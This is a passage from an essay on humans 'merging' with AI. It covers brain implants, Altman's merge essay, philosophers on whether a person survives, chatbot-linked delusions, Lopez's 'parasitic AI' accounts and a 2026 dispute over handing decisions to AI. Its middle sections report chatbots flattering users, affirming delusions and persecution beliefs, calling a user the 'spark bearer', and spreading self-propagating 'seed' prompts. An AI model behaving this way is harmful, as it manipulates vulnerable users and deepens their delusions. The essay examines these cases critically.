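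Many of these systems already use AI to interpret the signals. In one recent study, a paralysed participant typed 22 words a minute by trying to move their fingers, while an AI model guessed which letters the movements stood for. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports an error rate of 1.6%. A person will notice a misspelled word, but might not notice if better software began finishing their sentences with something plausible that they hadn't quite meant. This would matter even if the software had no wishes, and it is a more immediate worry about shared control than an AI that wants a body.

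### Altman and the merge

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, uses the term "merging" more broadly. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He wrote that the merge might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or that people might "just become really close friends with a chatbot".

He thinks merging is probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will fight, and it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise humans may be a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. The essay doesn't mention any novel or film, but it does mention Vinge's term, the singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made famous. Kurzweil expects humans and computers to essentially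 merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman has since put money into the idea. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised about $250 million. Its mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", and in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited, noisy signals. Some of Merge Labs' founders had worked on reading brain activity with ultrasound, which tracks blood flow. By October, the company had not said publicly what its interface would be for.

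Kurzweil has joined a different company, Subsense, which hopes to get particles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic headset. The headset it showed in September 2026 was a non-working mock-up, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

If using feeds and phones counts as merging, Altman is right that the merge has begun, but by that standard it began with television or earlier. People who read feeds are still separate people. His term "merge" covers everything from a habit like theirs to a decision like Kusanagi's, and the reasons for accepting one don't carry over to the other.

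### Whether the person would survive

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider explains why she doubts that people could be sure of surviving a merger with AI. She imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements and asks whether a customer who bought one would still be the same person afterward. Many enthusiasts think a person is a pattern of information, like a program, and that replacing brain tissue with chips would therefore be safe if the pattern continued.

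Schneider objects that a pattern can have copies. If a machine scanned your brain and ran the pattern in a robot while you were still sitting there, you wouldn't be in the robot, so having your pattern is not enough to make something you. A full merger would also fail a stricter test that required the pattern to continue in the same brain, because it eventually gets rid of that brain. Enhancement changes the pattern too, and nobody knows how much it can change before you are no longer the same person. Schneider also questions whether chips could support consciousness. If they couldn't, a merger might leave something that talked like the person but felt nothing.

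The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful about doing it slowly, and thinks gradual replacement is the way a person is most likely to survive. He imagines surgeons replacing neurons one at a time with parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it would be strange for their consciousness to vanish at one particular neuron, or to fade while they went on insisting that everything was fine. But even if he is right, his argument applies only to parts that do exactly what the old ones did, and Musk and Altman want to add abilities.

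Schneider recommends humility about the question and doesn't oppose implants that treat illness. Her argument applies little to anything Neuralink has built, because its N1 implant doesn't replace anything in the brain. The argument would begin to matter if an implant took over work that the brain used to do, particularly if the implant couldn't be removed.

### Why the AI would care

Even if the person survives, Altman's plan works only if the AI wants the partnership. Hudson (2017), replying to the essay on a personal blog, noticed that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Altman says that everyone on the team should care about everyone else, but connecting them doesn't make them care. The Blight, for example, is closely connected to its puppets but doesn't care about them.

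One reply is that the AI in an implant might not be a separate party. If its only goals are its user's, it is more like a better memory than a partner, and the question of whether it cares about the user doesn't arise. That would be fine, but it assumes that engineers can build a very capable AI that reliably does what its user wants. An AI that reliable would also be safe on a desktop computer, while an implant would give an unreliable one more direct access to the user.

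Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives another reply, that people may need to fuse with machines to keep understanding a world that AI has made too complicated. This argument doesn't depend on the AI's feelings, and people with better access to information might well supervise AIs better. But fusing for this purpose would require much more than 10 bits per second, and AIs are improving much faster than brain electrodes.

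### People who feel joined to a chatbot

By 2025 some people believed they had formed a special bond with an AI, without any physical connection to it. For the Rolling Stone article *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, Miles Klee spoke to the wife of a mechanic in Idaho. Her husband had started using ChatGPT to solve problems at work and translate Spanish. It told him that his questions had brought it to life, and it called him the "spark bearer". Philip K. Dick also thought that a greater mind had singled him out, but he couldn't question it whenever he wanted, as the mechanic could with ChatGPT.

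Adele Lopez collected many such cases in "The Rise of Parasitic AI" (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, after looking through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She describes a pattern that became much more common in April 2025, mainly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user comes to believe that a character has awakened in the chatbot. The character talks a lot about spirals, and it and the user may call themselves a "dyad". The user then posts the character's manifestos online, along with "seeds", which are prompts meant to awaken a similar character in other people's chatbots. Lopez noticed that many of these users took psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a history of mental illness or brain injury, or were already interested in mysticism.

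Lopez's account is useful as a description, but she sought out people who posted about their dyads, so we can't learn from it how many there are or what usually happens to them. She thinks the pattern overlaps with psychosis but is distinct from it. A person can wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious without being ill.

Doctors and researchers have mostly studied people who became ill. In *Delusions by Design?* (2025), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues found recurring beliefs in cases reported by the press: that the person had discovered a hidden truth about reality, that the AI was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was talking to her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot at first said it couldn't replace him, but later became more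 encouraging and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and hardly sleeping, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital but later relapsed after again going without sleep and returning to the chatbot.

There is no good count of delusions caused by chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users, but some of them would have been ill anyway, and signs in a conversation aren't a diagnosis. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the most serious, the AI agreed that a user was being persecuted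 or had a grand spiritual identity.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users is probably part of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, and said it had given too much weight to whether users clicked thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more highly than others. So the training that Christiano worries about, which rewards whatever scores well, could produce a chatbot that encourages delusions without anyone intending it to. It is harder to explain why most flattered users stay well, and nobody has yet separated the effects of the chatbot from those of drugs, lost sleep, loneliness and earlier illness.

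Lopez's word "parasitic" fits part of what she describes. A character that persuades people to post seeds will turn up in more conversations than one that doesn't, and some of those people lose sleep, friends or money. A parasite such as *Toxoplasma* doesn't need to want anything, but readers will naturally assume a motive when the parasite can write fluently about its longing to survive. Chain letters also spread because they contain instructions to copy them. A language model asked to play an awakened being will tend to write what such a being would say, and users pass on the versions they like best. This could produce everything Lopez saw. A model might still want to spread, but nobody has shown that one does, and the character's claim that it does is poor evidence.

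### Handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of the biggest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once an AI can prevent deaths better than any person, refusing to let it is hard to defend. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves when statistics show that they crash less than human drivers.

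Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days before the article that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Altman had said curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future.

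Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, it wouldn't justify giving up self-government. This objection "applies word for word against governance by AI", he said in the post, which is reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. JC Denton tells Helios much the same thing in *Deus Ex*.

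Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs and one that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" as marketing while automating the same work as everybody else.

The executives seem to agree that an AI shouldn't rule. They disagree partly about what Amodei's earlier remarks meant. The distinction he draws is sensible but gets harder to apply as the tasks grow. Driving one car and deciding which patients a country's hospitals treat first are both tasks, but whoever does the second has a good deal of power. Amodei has said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse than an AI would, but he hasn't given a rule for identifying them.

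The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is going on. People might then keep the legal right to overrule an AI without knowing when to use it.

A government could give an AI authority without any implants by passing a law, and a hospital could do it by telling its staff to follow the AI's advice. Either could take the authority back as long as it still employed people who knew how to do the work.
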